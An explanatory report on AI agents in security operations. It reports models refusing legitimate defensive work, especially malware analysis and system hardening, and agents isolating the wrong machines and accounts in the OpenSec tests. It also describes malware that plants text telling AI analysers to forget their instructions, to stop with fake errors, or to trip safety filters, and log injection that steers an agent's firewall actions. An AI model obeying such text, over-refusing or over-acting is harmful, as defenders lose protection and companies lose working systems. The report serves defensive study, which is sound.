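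Grouping similar alerts into one case helps more against simple floods. Two rules produced nearly all the attack alerts that Tsegai and colleagues replayed, so software could have combined most of them into a few cases. An attacker can respond by varying addresses and targets until the alerts no longer look alike. Grouping can also hide an attack if the agent closes a whole group after examining only a few of its alerts. Among the replayed alerts, an analyst would have wanted to see the few about privilege escalation separately.

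A SOC can also set a budget for each investigation, in time or in tokens, the unit by which AI companies charge. A limit of three minutes would reduce the 20 long investigations from 400 minutes of work to 60. But investigating a real attack may take more than three minutes, so the SOC also has to decide what happens to a case that reaches the limit. If the software closes it, an attacker can escape detection by making the attack too complicated to investigate within the budget.

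### Ceilings on spending and context

A SOC that rents its model from a cloud provider can often avoid the queue by running more investigations at once, but it pays for each one. At a hypothetical ten cents per investigation, 400 extra alerts an hour would cost $960 a day, which a large company could afford for a while and a small one might not. Zhao and colleagues list rising token costs at high alert volumes, along with delay, among the practical drawbacks of triage with cloud models.

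Defenders also have more work than attackers in normal operation. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, points out that an attacker needs to find only one way in, whereas a defender has to analyse a massive amount of telemetry to find the anomalies. Attackers can also make each analysis more expensive. The security software company Elastic used AI to develop ways of obfuscating programs, which makes the code hard to read but still able to run. Several were effective against the model it tested, and its researchers expect such work to make analysis by language models much more expensive and less reliable.

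A model is also limited by its context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once, so software has to shorten or split anything longer. ESET, a security company, describes a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package's main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the harmful part began, apparently to fill the window before the model got that far.

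Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) measured the effect of file size on 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Seven models judged the scripts in 18,400 requests. They detected nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. The large files were mostly ordinary code from well-known libraries. Part of a large file may have fallen outside the context window, but Cloudflare found that even when the whole file fitted, the models missed harmful lines because so much harmless code surrounded them. A larger window would solve only part of the problem. The experiment appears to compare different scripts, rather than the same script at different lengths, so the large ones may also have been harder to judge for other reasons.

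### Malware that addresses the model

Analysts increasingly ask a language model what a suspicious file does. The model reads everything in the file, including comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. Malware authors have begun to use comments and other unused text to address the model.

An early example was Skynet, a half-finished malware prototype that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the text inside it, which told the AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. When the researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the planted text and continued their analysis. Check Point still expected more and better attempts, because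 malware authors had responded to sandboxes, the isolated computers on which analysts run suspicious files, by inventing hundreds of tricks to detect or escape them.

A year later, *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, described a more elaborate attempt in a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fabricated system messages. Some claim that the session's access has expired, memory or disk space has run out, or operations have failed repeatedly. Others falsely warn of security flaws. The markers around the messages imitate those that triage software puts around its own prompts.

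Gaslight's messages give an agent reasons to abort, shorten or refuse the analysis, whereas Skynet's text was meant to produce a clean verdict. This could plausibly work because agents receive real error messages from the software that runs them, and often have to stop or retry in response. But SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and reported no test of the messages on any model. Antivirus engines on VirusTotal that inspect files without running them still failed to recognise Gaslight on 23 June, but this is not evidence of whether the 38 messages work, because they target language models.

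Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traced text meant to mislead or stop AI analysis through 84 samples from four malware families, which Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques turned the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, a figure that covers both false verdicts and stopped analysis. A technique that fails two times out of three may still be worth adding, since the attacker only has to write a few lines of text. One two-line comment, which claimed that a remote-control program generated prime numbers, appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

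Fetterman also points out that planted text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it. As with text planted in logs, though, a search for fixed phrases finds only wording that defenders already know.

### When the safety filter stops the analysis

AI companies train their models to decline requests for dangerous material, and many also run a separate safety filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Both can hinder defenders, whose work requires examining dangerous material. An attacker can exploit this by adding text that has nothing to do with the malware but is likely to provoke a refusal.

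Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reported such text in June 2026. Socket, a company that checks software packages for malware, was tracking a campaign that had reached 471 malicious package versions on npm and PyPI, the equivalent library for the programming language Python. The malware stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers. Its main file began with a long comment that contained fake system instructions and material meant to violate an AI company's usage policy. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, says this material was about nuclear and biological weapons.

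Socket called the comment a practical trick against naive systems that rely on a language model first, but "not a magical bypass". Detection rules, tools that decode hidden code and checks on a program's behaviour all still worked. Socket's own AI scanner flagged one package from the campaign, but that package lacked the file with the comment, so the result does not show how the scanner would have responded to the comment.

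In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, gave a file from the same campaign to several models in the ways that people commonly use them. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setup (chatbot, programming interface and coding agent). Google's Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but Gemini's filter blocked the response through the programming interface, which an automated scanner would normally use. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the file to the end and reported both the malware and the planted text.

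In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the models begin to describe the malware correctly before the filter replaced the response with a refusal. A more capable model would not have helped, because the filter caused the refusal. He tested only one file, and he warns that results will change as companies adjust their filters.

State-backed attackers have adopted the technique too. ESET found that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script containing a comment that asked for help with a nuclear weapon. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) adds that the group has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to use AI, but does not report measuring its effect. The Indian Express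 reports that defenders have also started planting such text to stop attackers' AI agents.

### Refusals without an attacker

Models also refuse defensive work when no attacker has planted text to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live systems in a US national competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack). The models refused no requests about log analysis, so a triage agent may work normally until it has to examine a suspicious file.

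The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, against 11.6% of those that did not. Requests that mention authorisation may be more sensitive, so the researchers removed the statements from those requests and tried them again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements had caused many of the refusals. One possible reason is that attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models have learned to associate the claim with attacks.

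These figures probably overstate the problem for a SOC in late 2026, because the three models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. But an agent that is refused may carry on without the answer and report the task complete, instead of rewording the request as a student could. An agent's standing instructions also usually state that it does authorised security work, and statements of that kind raised the refusal rate. Cisco Talos still sees a growing problem, which it calls the AI "safety penalty" in *The story behind the intelligence*, one of its newsletters.

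By contrast, IT Brew reports that when Talos examined real attackers' requests to AI coding tools in August 2026, it found that a plain claim of permission was usually enough to make the model comply. The two findings concern different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other. But in both cases the model had to judge a claim it could not verify, which led it to refuse legitimate defenders in the first case and help criminals in the second.

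### Trusted access and other replies

In trusted-access programmes, the AI company makes that judgement instead of the model. It verifies that a customer does security work, then relaxes some restrictions on that customer's account. This should reduce ordinary refusals like those Campbell and colleagues counted. It may do little against planted text, because a verified defender's scanner still receives the attacker's comment. If the programme relaxes only the rules on hacking, a planted passage about nuclear weapons could still trigger the filter.

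*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of the user's stated purpose. The criteria are how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the request is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. An AI company could then allow a common defensive task even if it involves an exploit. To resist planted text, the company would also have to apply these criteria to the defender's request, and not to everything in the attached file.

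SOCs can act without waiting for AI companies. Cohen and Fetterman both advise presenting a file to the model as evidence and never as instructions. This may help against fake error messages, but a forbidden passage inside the marked evidence can still trigger a filter that checks the whole input. Software could remove comments before the model receives the file, since the program runs without them. A reader of Schneier's blog points out that variable names can also hold such text. Removing all readable text would also remove much of what the model needs to understand the program.

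The most dependable defence is to change what happens after the AI refuses. A scanner that reports only whether it found malware will treat a refusal as a clean result, so it fails open. Cohen and ESET both recommend treating a missing answer as a reason for further checks. The scanner therefore needs a third result, "not analysed", which keeps the alert open or holds back the package until something else has examined it. Planted text can also help with detection, because ordinary software has no reason to address an AI analyst. In Cloudflare's test, models flagged 99% of the malicious scripts when false safety notices made up more than a quarter of the file.

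Sending every unfinished analysis to a person would bring back the overload. If the attacker's 400 extra alerts an hour all contained refusal-triggering text, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 33 analysts. ESET warns that attackers can also steer an agent towards actions that require human review and use the delay. It makes sense to try automated checks first, such as fixed detection rules, a sandbox or a second model from another company. Cohen's test supports using a second model, since three of the models read the file that Claude's filter had blocked. A person would then receive only the unresolved cases. The SOC should count these separately, because a sudden rise in refusals or exhausted budgets may be the first sign of an attack.

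## Containment of the wrong target, by error or by manipulation

False containment stops legitimate work immediately, whether or not there is an intruder, while a missed attack leaves the network running with an intruder inside it. An analyst who misreads an alert usually loses a few minutes, but software that acts on the same misreading can cut off an employee, a payment system or a whole office. Such mistakes happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. The attacker then has no reason to hide the deceptive activity, because the defence must detect it for the trick to work.

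### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from real attacks. Its AI flags 99% of the real attacks and 1% of the harmless alerts. It therefore flags about 10 real attacks (99% of 10) and about 100 harmless alerts (1% of 9,990). If the software isolates a machine for every flagged alert, it isolates about ten legitimate machines for each compromised one.

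Most people expect a much higher figure than 9% because they overlook the base rate, which is the share of real attacks among all the alerts before anyone has judged them. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

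The calculation follows from Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, d the share of real attacks that the detector flags and f the share of harmless alerts that it flags, then the share of flagged alerts that are real is:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this formula to the same 10,000 alerts with different detectors.

| Real attacks flagged (d) | Harmless alerts flagged (f) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
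|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 70% | 1% | 7.0 | 99.9 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |

The result depends almost entirely on the false alarms, because there are only 10 attacks and catching more of them changes little. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

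Axelsson worried about how false alarms affect the person who receives them. Studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Operators who have lost faith ignore false alarms as well as real attacks, whereas software with containment rights would carry out an isolation for every alarm, true or false.

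Accuracy in a test with a high share of attack alerts is a poor guide to how many legitimate machines an agent would isolate in an ordinary week. In the recording that Tsegai and colleagues replayed, 18% of the alerts belonged to the attack. At that base rate, about 96% of the alerts flagged by the detector in the first row would be real, although the detector itself has not changed.

Microsoft claims 99% precision for its automatic containment. That figure corresponds to the last column of the table, so it is a much stronger claim than 99% detection. Achieving it in the example would require a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless alert in 100,000. Microsoft says it combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud services, and first runs new detectors in an audit mode. Its models include small language models and older statistical methods. The figure comes from real customers'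 data, but Microsoft grades the results itself, partly with machine learning.

Combining signals can remove most false alarms if the signals fail for different reasons. If a second check with the same error rates examined the 110 alerts in the example, it would confirm about 10 real attacks and one false alarm, so about 91% of the remaining alerts would be real. But errors often have a common cause. An administrator who scans the company's servers may set off a network rule and an endpoint rule at the same time, in which case the second alert adds almost no evidence. An attacker trying to trigger a response can also produce evidence for several checks at once.

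*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal from an intrusion detector is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The confidence threshold for automated action should depend on the damage a wrong response would do.

### Agents that find the attacker and contain others too

The base-rate calculation assumes that each alarm leads to one response against one target. A defence agent chooses its targets, so it can recognise an attack and still contain the wrong machines. *OpenSec* (Barnes, early 2026) measures this kind of error.

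Each test episode simulates one incident. An attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches valuable data and tries to steal it. A language model plays the attacker, but fixed rules keep it to these stages. The defence agent can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. It has 15 steps, and the attack continues while it investigates. Software then compares every action the agent took with a list of what the attacker controlled. The agent earns no containment credit for actions it only describes in its written report.

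Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. An episode counts as having an error if the agent contained at least one wrong target. The fourth column of the table gives the share of containment actions taken after the agent had retrieved trusted evidence about the targeted machine, account or domain.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions that followed a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
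|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

According to Barnes, every model identified the real threat when it acted, and the errors came from also acting against other targets. In a real company, the agent would have stopped the intruder but also taken down legitimate services.

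The error rates are per episode, not per alert or action. GPT-5.2's rate of 82.5% means that it contained something legitimate in 33 of its 40 episodes. For all four models, Barnes found 0.42 to 0.44 wrong containments for each correct one, so roughly three in ten containment actions were wrong. The per-episode rate is still useful because a single wrong isolation can stop a company's work.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful, and Barnes describes it as partly calibrated, meaning that its readiness to act corresponds somewhat better to whether action is right. Much of its advantage comes from acting less often. It contained nothing in 15 episodes, although every episode included a real attack. In the 25 episodes where it did contain something, it made at least one wrong choice in 18, or 72%. The equivalent rates were 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2, so when the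 models did act, their error rates were much closer than they appear in the table.

Waiting longer did not clearly make the agents' actions more accurate. GPT-5.2 began containment at about the fourth step, before the simulated attacker had moved to another machine, while Claude typically investigated for 70% of the episode, yet their ratios of wrong to correct actions were almost the same. Checking evidence first did not reliably prevent errors. An agent can retrieve a trusted record about a machine and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. DeepSeek checked evidence before acting most often, but made a wrong containment in more episodes than Gemini or Claude.

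A check matters even when the agent picks the right target. An agent that isolates the attacker's machine without looking up any evidence about it has guessed correctly, and the same habit will lead it to isolate the wrong machine when a similar-looking incident involves a different one. Barnes therefore counts unchecked actions separately from wrong ones.

### A score that rewards containing everything

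OpenSec also gives each model an overall score, which is a misleading guide to deployment. A correct containment earns one point, a wrong one loses half a point, and a missed one carries no penalty. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), a public ranking based on the benchmark, adds that the penalty for wrong containments is capped at one point for each type of action. An agent that isolated every machine in the company would therefore gain a point for the right machine and lose at most one for all the others.

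As a result, DeepSeek had the highest total score of the four models (3.45) and Claude had the lowest (2.37), even though Claude had the fewest episodes of wrong containment. A buyer who saw only the total scores would probably choose the wrong product. Barnes deliberately omitted a penalty for missed containment, to focus first on whether agents choose the right targets, and warns that the total score is not a sufficient basis for deployment.

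The score matters more if a developer trains a model on it. Barnes trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, this way. After training, it made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes and a correct one in 47.5%. Barnes calls the experiment preliminary and does not claim a clear improvement over Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. A training score needs to penalise both wrong and missed containments, because a model can otherwise improve its score by containing more or by containing nothing.

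### How far the OpenSec results reach

Every OpenSec episode contains an attack, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent would contain something when there is no attack. Axelsson's calculation depends on that rate, so 82.5% cannot be used as the false-alarm rate in the formula above. An agent might act less often when it finds no sign of an intruder, or it might mistake an administrator's scan for an attack and begin to isolate machines.

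The sample is also small, at 40 episodes per model. Chance can shift a rate by about 12 to 15 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude is probably real, but the order of the models between them is uncertain. Barnes did not test human analysts on the same incidents. An experienced analyst limited to 15 steps against an active attacker would surely isolate a legitimate machine sometimes, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much worse the agents are.

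Some details of the test may have encouraged action. The agent's instructions listed every containment tool with usage examples, which could suggest that the agent was supposed to use them. The test also limited how much the models could reason. According to the Index, responses were limited to 600 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran without the extended reasoning that a company might switch on for such work.

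During development, Barnes noticed that models contained fewer targets when the simulated records lacked realistic details about their origin and reliability. A less realistic test may therefore make an agent appear more cautious than it would be in a working SOC.

The Index of February 2026 added two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, for a total of 240 episodes. One of the added models had the highest rate of episodes with a wrong containment, 97.5% (39 of 40), up from the previous high of 82.5%. The lowest rate remained 45%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Kimi reasoned before answering by default and Opus did not. Still, the results do not support the hope that restraint improves automatically as models become more capable.

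### Planted names in the agent's commands

Every OpenSec incident also includes planted text, of three kinds. The obvious kind is an order to the agent to ignore its instructions. The contextual kind fits into the SOC's own material and uses its wording. The complex kind spreads the instruction over several steps or languages. Barnes counted an attack as successful when the agent issued a command containing a detail, such as a machine name or domain, that appeared only in the planted text.

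Obvious text succeeded in at most 7% of cases and complex text in at most 10%. Contextual text succeeded in 15% with Gemini and DeepSeek, 20% with Claude and 25% with GPT-5.2. Similarly, in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, crude orders almost never changed a label but false claims of authority often did.

Pandey and Bhujang's model could only give a wrong answer, whereas OpenSec's agents could isolate machines. A successful injection in OpenSec did not necessarily lead to false containment, because the planted name might have ended up in a harmless log search. But an attacker who can choose a name that appears in the agent's commands may also be able to choose what the agent isolates. Claude's result shows that caution about containment does not protect against this. Barnes treats caution and resistance to injection as separate properties, which a SOC would have to test separately.

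### Provoking a defence into harming its owner

Attackers could turn automatic responses against their owners long before anyone gave a language model access to a firewall. Every message on the internet carries its sender's address, but the sender's own software writes that address, so an attacker can forge, or "spoof", it. If a company's firewall automatically blocks any address that an attack appears to come from, an attacker can spoof the address of the company's DNS server or largest customer to get it blocked.

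An attacker who spoofs an address normally cannot complete an exchange that requires an answer, such as opening an ordinary web connection, because the replies go to the forged address. A firewall is therefore much harder to fool if it waits for a completed connection before it blocks an address.

In the mid-2000s, some systems tried to stop new computer worms by studying suspicious traffic and generating a signature, a pattern that identifies the worm. A filter at the edge of the network then blocked everything that matched. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could manipulate such a system into producing a signature that also matched legitimate traffic, so the filter would block the company's own users. The attack is named after allergies, in which the immune system reacts to something harmless.

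Chung and Mok later argued that testing each new signature against a sample of normal traffic, and discarding it if it matches, does not solve the problem. They presented two further attacks that this check cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common features. A sample also cannot include a web page that the company will publish next week, so a signature that blocks only that page would pass the check today and cause an outage later.

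The same difficulty affects a defence agent that compares activity with past behaviour. Its records of what is normal are incomplete, and an attacker may know which legitimate activity is too new or too rare to appear in them. A company's yearly payroll run or emergency recovery procedure would be a suitable target, because both involve unusual access to many systems and are expensive to interrupt.

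### Eighteen disabled accounts

An attacker can also provoke false containment through real malicious activity. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes an attacker who deliberately triggers high-confidence detections so that the defence shuts users out. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports the experiment behind the paper. Enriquez built a test company with 18 user accounts, protected by Microsoft Defender's attack disruption, and then imitated an intruder working by hand under several of the accounts. Defender disabled all 18, including that of the domain administrator, who controls the whole Windows network, and nobody could use the domain any more.

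This result did not involve planted text, so defences against prompt injection would not have helped. Measuring precision might not reveal the failure either, because disabling an account that an intruder has used counts as a correct response, even if disabling all such accounts together does more damage than the intruder could. CSO Online quotes Enriquez as saying that such systems "do not consistently account for system-level impact in their enforcement decisions".

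The experiment does not show how easily an outsider could do the same. An attacker would probably need many stolen passwords or a strong foothold in the network to act under many accounts, and someone with that much access can do harm in other ways. Reaching every account in a company with 10,000 employees would also take far more activity. But Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, warns that if a company leaves these functions unconfigured, attackers can use them to disrupt administrators' accounts and so delay the response. An attacker with that aim may need to disable only a handful of accounts.

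Microsoft did not comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption switched on because an intruder can do significant damage to a business with even a few extra minutes. It recommends adjusting the settings for particular groups instead of opting out. Customers can exclude chosen users, devices and addresses, although Microsoft's documentation advises against this because exclusions weaken the protection. The advice is reasonable, but leaves customers with a difficult choice about administrators' accounts. An intruder who steals an excluded account can keep using it, but without exclusions an intruder may be able to lock out the people who would repair the damage.

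Microsoft also stresses that a security team can undo every automatic action, which reduces the harm if someone still has a working account with permission to do so. When an account exists both on the company's own servers and in Microsoft's cloud, Defender disables both copies, so a locked-out administrator may not be able to sign in through the cloud instead. Isolating machines carries less risk because Microsoft limits it to workstations, not servers, for now and releases them automatically after a time.

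Reversing containment takes longer when analysts don't realise that their own software imposed it. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a new password and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts saw restrictions spreading from machine to machine and mistook them for an intruder moving through the network. They called in the security leadership before anyone realised that Defender was responsible. The containment was correct but still caused an emergency. If an attacker deliberately provoked an outage, the same confusion would give them more time.

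### From a log entry to the firewall

An attacker may be able to choose what a defence agent contains by writing the target into a log. Nguyen (2026) calls this "actuator hijacking". An actuator turns a signal into a physical action, such as a motor that closes a valve. In a SOC, the equivalent is the tool that blocks an address or isolates a machine.

As with other text planted in logs, the attacker needs no access to the SOC, only a way to cause activity that a monitored machine records. A language model receives the record and selects a response, and software sends a new firewall rule to the machines, all without a person's approval. Nguyen argues that earlier research on prompt injection in SOCs covered only wrong labels, poor summaries and bad advice, and should have gone on to the next stage. In a system that acts on its own, the injected text can lead directly to a privileged action.

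Nguyen divides the attacks into five categories:

- Detection suppression hides an attack.
- Adversarial enforcement makes the defence act against its own network, which causes a denial of service.
- Blast-radius leverage, as the name suggests, enlarges the damage that one response does.
- Incident-integrity manipulation falsifies the account of what happened.
- Context bleed is apparently the spread of text from one part of the model's input into decisions about another.

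Only adversarial enforcement necessarily produces false containment. The first category is the older problem of a missed attack, except that the system might now also remove an existing block. A false account of the incident can do lasting harm, because an analyst who wants to reverse a wrong response will read that account to learn why the software acted.

To test the idea, Nguyen ran eight scenarios from four categories against a deployed detection-and-response system. Without special defences, the attack succeeded in three. In one of these, the system blocked the network gateway, the device through which traffic enters and leaves the network. An attacker who wanted to take the company offline would otherwise have had to flood its connection or break into the gateway. Blocking the gateway may also cut machines off from the server that would send the correction, and someone would then have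 to repair them on site. A defence Nguyen designed stopped all eight attacks.

Three successes out of eight show that the attack is possible, but eight scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would work. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, the true success rate could lie anywhere between about 9% and 76%. Nguyen describes the work as a case study of one model in one deployment. The other five attacks failed without any special defence. Another model might resist all eight scenarios or none, and a different product might not allow its model to block a gateway.

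OpenSec provides some independent support. Across four models, planted names entered the agents' commands in up to a quarter of cases with contextual text, although this was a simulation with no real firewall. Together, the two studies make actuator hijacking a credible danger for any system that lets a model fill in the target of a response, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely it is.

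An attacker might benefit even from outages that last only a few minutes. Axelsson mentions advice from 1948, about burglar alarms, that an intruder should strike while a building is in normal use, because guards used to false alarms react less strictly. A company whose software keeps isolating the sales department may respond similarly, by exempting more machines from automatic containment or switching it off. The attacker could then begin the real intrusion against a defence that again needs a person to act.

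## How intruders gain privileges and move between accounts and machines

An intruder rarely begins with the access the attack needs. A successful phishing email usually provides one ordinary employee's account on one computer, which is not enough to open the payroll database or delete the backups. Lindemulder and Kosinski write in IBM's explainer *What is privilege escalation?* that attackers prefer such accounts because companies have more of them and protect them less well than administrators' accounts. Much of the remaining work is using that first account to gain more access.

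### Vertical, horizontal and lateral

Vertical privilege escalation gives an intruder more rights. For example, a shop assistant who can only record sales in the till software escalates vertically by finding a way to use the manager's function for cancelling them.

In horizontal escalation, a user gains access to another account with the same privileges as their own. *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, by the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of an online banking customer who can see another customer's information.

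In lateral movement, an intruder uses access to one machine or service to reach another. For example, an intruder who controls the receptionist's computer might use it to log in to the office file server.

Someone who logs in to a colleague's laptop with the colleague's password changes both account and machine in one step, which may be why writers often blur the terms. Lindemulder and Kosinski, for example, treat lateral movement as another name for horizontal escalation. But the difference matters for containment. Disabling an account does little if the intruder has another on the same machine, and an intruder whose password works on other machines can continue there after one is isolated.

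Many security products label their alerts with categories from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour run by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under the aims they serve, called tactics. The release described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 227 techniques and 15 tactics for company networks. Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement are both tactics, but horizontal escalation is not. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* defines that tactic as gaining "higher-level permissions", but its examples include an ordinary user account with access to a specific system. Taking over the account of a colleague of the same rank might therefore count as privilege escalation in ATT&CK if that account can open a server that the intruder could not.

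### Why one account leads to another

Intruders most often gain privileges because accounts have more rights than their owners need. An employee who changes department often keeps the old permissions and receives new ones, so whoever steals the account gets both. In October 2023, two US government security agencies, NSA and CISA, listed poor separation of users' and administrators' rights among the ten most common misconfigurations their teams had found in large organisations.

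Intruders can also use stolen credentials. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, a key or the session cookie that keeps someone logged in to a website. People reuse passwords, and programmers leave them in files. Computers also keep some credentials in memory, and Microsoft warns that an intruder who extracts them from one machine can use them to reach more privileged accounts. Local accounts exist on a single machine. If an organisation gives them the same password on many machines, an intruder who learns it on one can use it on all of them, as the local accounts entry in MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) describes. Asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, blocks many stolen passwords, but it may not block a stolen session cookie, because the real user has already passed the check.

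Misconfiguration can let an intruder gain privileges even when every password is secret. For example, a program that runs with an administrator's rights may be stored in a folder that everyone can edit. Unpatched software, which lacks the manufacturer's latest corrections, may contain a known flaw that lets users exceed their assigned rights. NSA and CISA's list also includes poor patching.

Systems also trust one another by design. A company's software deployment tool can install programs on every computer, so an intruder who controls the tool can too. Security tools carry the same risk. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017, still updated) records that the group TeamPCP stole credentials belonging to open-source security scanners and used them to push malicious code to everything the scanners could reach. A defence agent with containment rights would be a similarly attractive target.

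Many networks make such trust easy to exploit because they have few internal barriers. In *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, Grooten (2018) compared the inside of many networks to an open-plan office, behind a perimeter that organisations often protect quite well. Segmentation adds internal barriers by dividing a network into parts with controlled connections between them. NSA and CISA's list also includes a lack of segmentation.

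### An intrusion as a search

These causes fit into a simple version of what security researchers call an attack graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node pairs an account with a machine on which the intruder can use it. An edge leads from one node to another if an intruder at the first could gain the second. Escalation changes the account, and lateral movement changes the machine. The intruder looks for a path from the first stolen account to a node that gives enough control for the attack.

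A company with 1,000 accounts and 1,000 machines has a million possible pairs of account and machine. An intruder can't use most of them, because most accounts cannot log in to most machines, but the intruder needs only one path. The table shows a path through five nodes in a small company where employees A and B share a computer and B also looks after the booking program on a server.

| Node | How the intruder gets there | Kind of step | How to remove the edge |
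|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A, shared computer | A enters a password on a phishing site | Start | |
| Colleague B, shared computer | B's password is in a file that A can open | Horizontal | Delete the file and change the password |
| Colleague B, booking server | B has permission to log in there | Lateral | Let B log in only from a separate, protected computer |
| Service account, booking server | A wrong setting lets B use the account that runs the booking program | Vertical | Correct the setting |
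| Network administrator, booking server | The administrator left a credential that only the service account can read | Vertical | Keep administrators' credentials off ordinary servers |

The second step involves no fault at all. B needs access to the server, and the intruder uses it exactly as B would.

Removing any one of the four edges breaks this path, but some are more useful to remove than others. If another colleague, C, also looks after the booking program and has a weak password, the intruder can reach the server through C instead, so deleting the file that contains B's password achieves little. Correcting the setting still works, because both routes pass through the service account. Keeping the administrator's credential off the server works too, and also stops an intruder who enters through a flaw in the booking program without needing A, B or C.

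The company could find these shared edges in advance because it has records of who may log in where. MITRE recommends regular audits of accounts and permissions for this purpose. The intruder starts without these records and has to search from each new node, guess which edges exist, and turn back when a guess is wrong.

The model leaves out that some steps need two conditions at once, such as a password and an open network connection. It also leaves out that an intruder keeps earlier nodes while gaining new ones. If the SOC disables B's account after the intruder has reached the service account, the path the intruder used is gone, but the intruder is still on the server.

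### Ten tries at a step that usually fails

An intruder who can keep trying does not need reliable methods. If a step works 30% of the time, it fails 70% of the time. Ten independent tries all fail with a probability of 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3%. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

Retries make a larger difference over a whole path. With one try at each of the four steps in the example, the intruder would reach the administrator's account less than 1% of the time (0.3^4), compared with about 89% with up to ten tries at each step.

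Trying again takes time, so the intruder must also keep the access already gained. ATT&CK has a separate tactic for this, Persistence, which covers ways to keep access after a restart or a password change. MITRE notes that persistence techniques often overlap with privilege escalation techniques, because some features that restart a program automatically also run it with higher rights.

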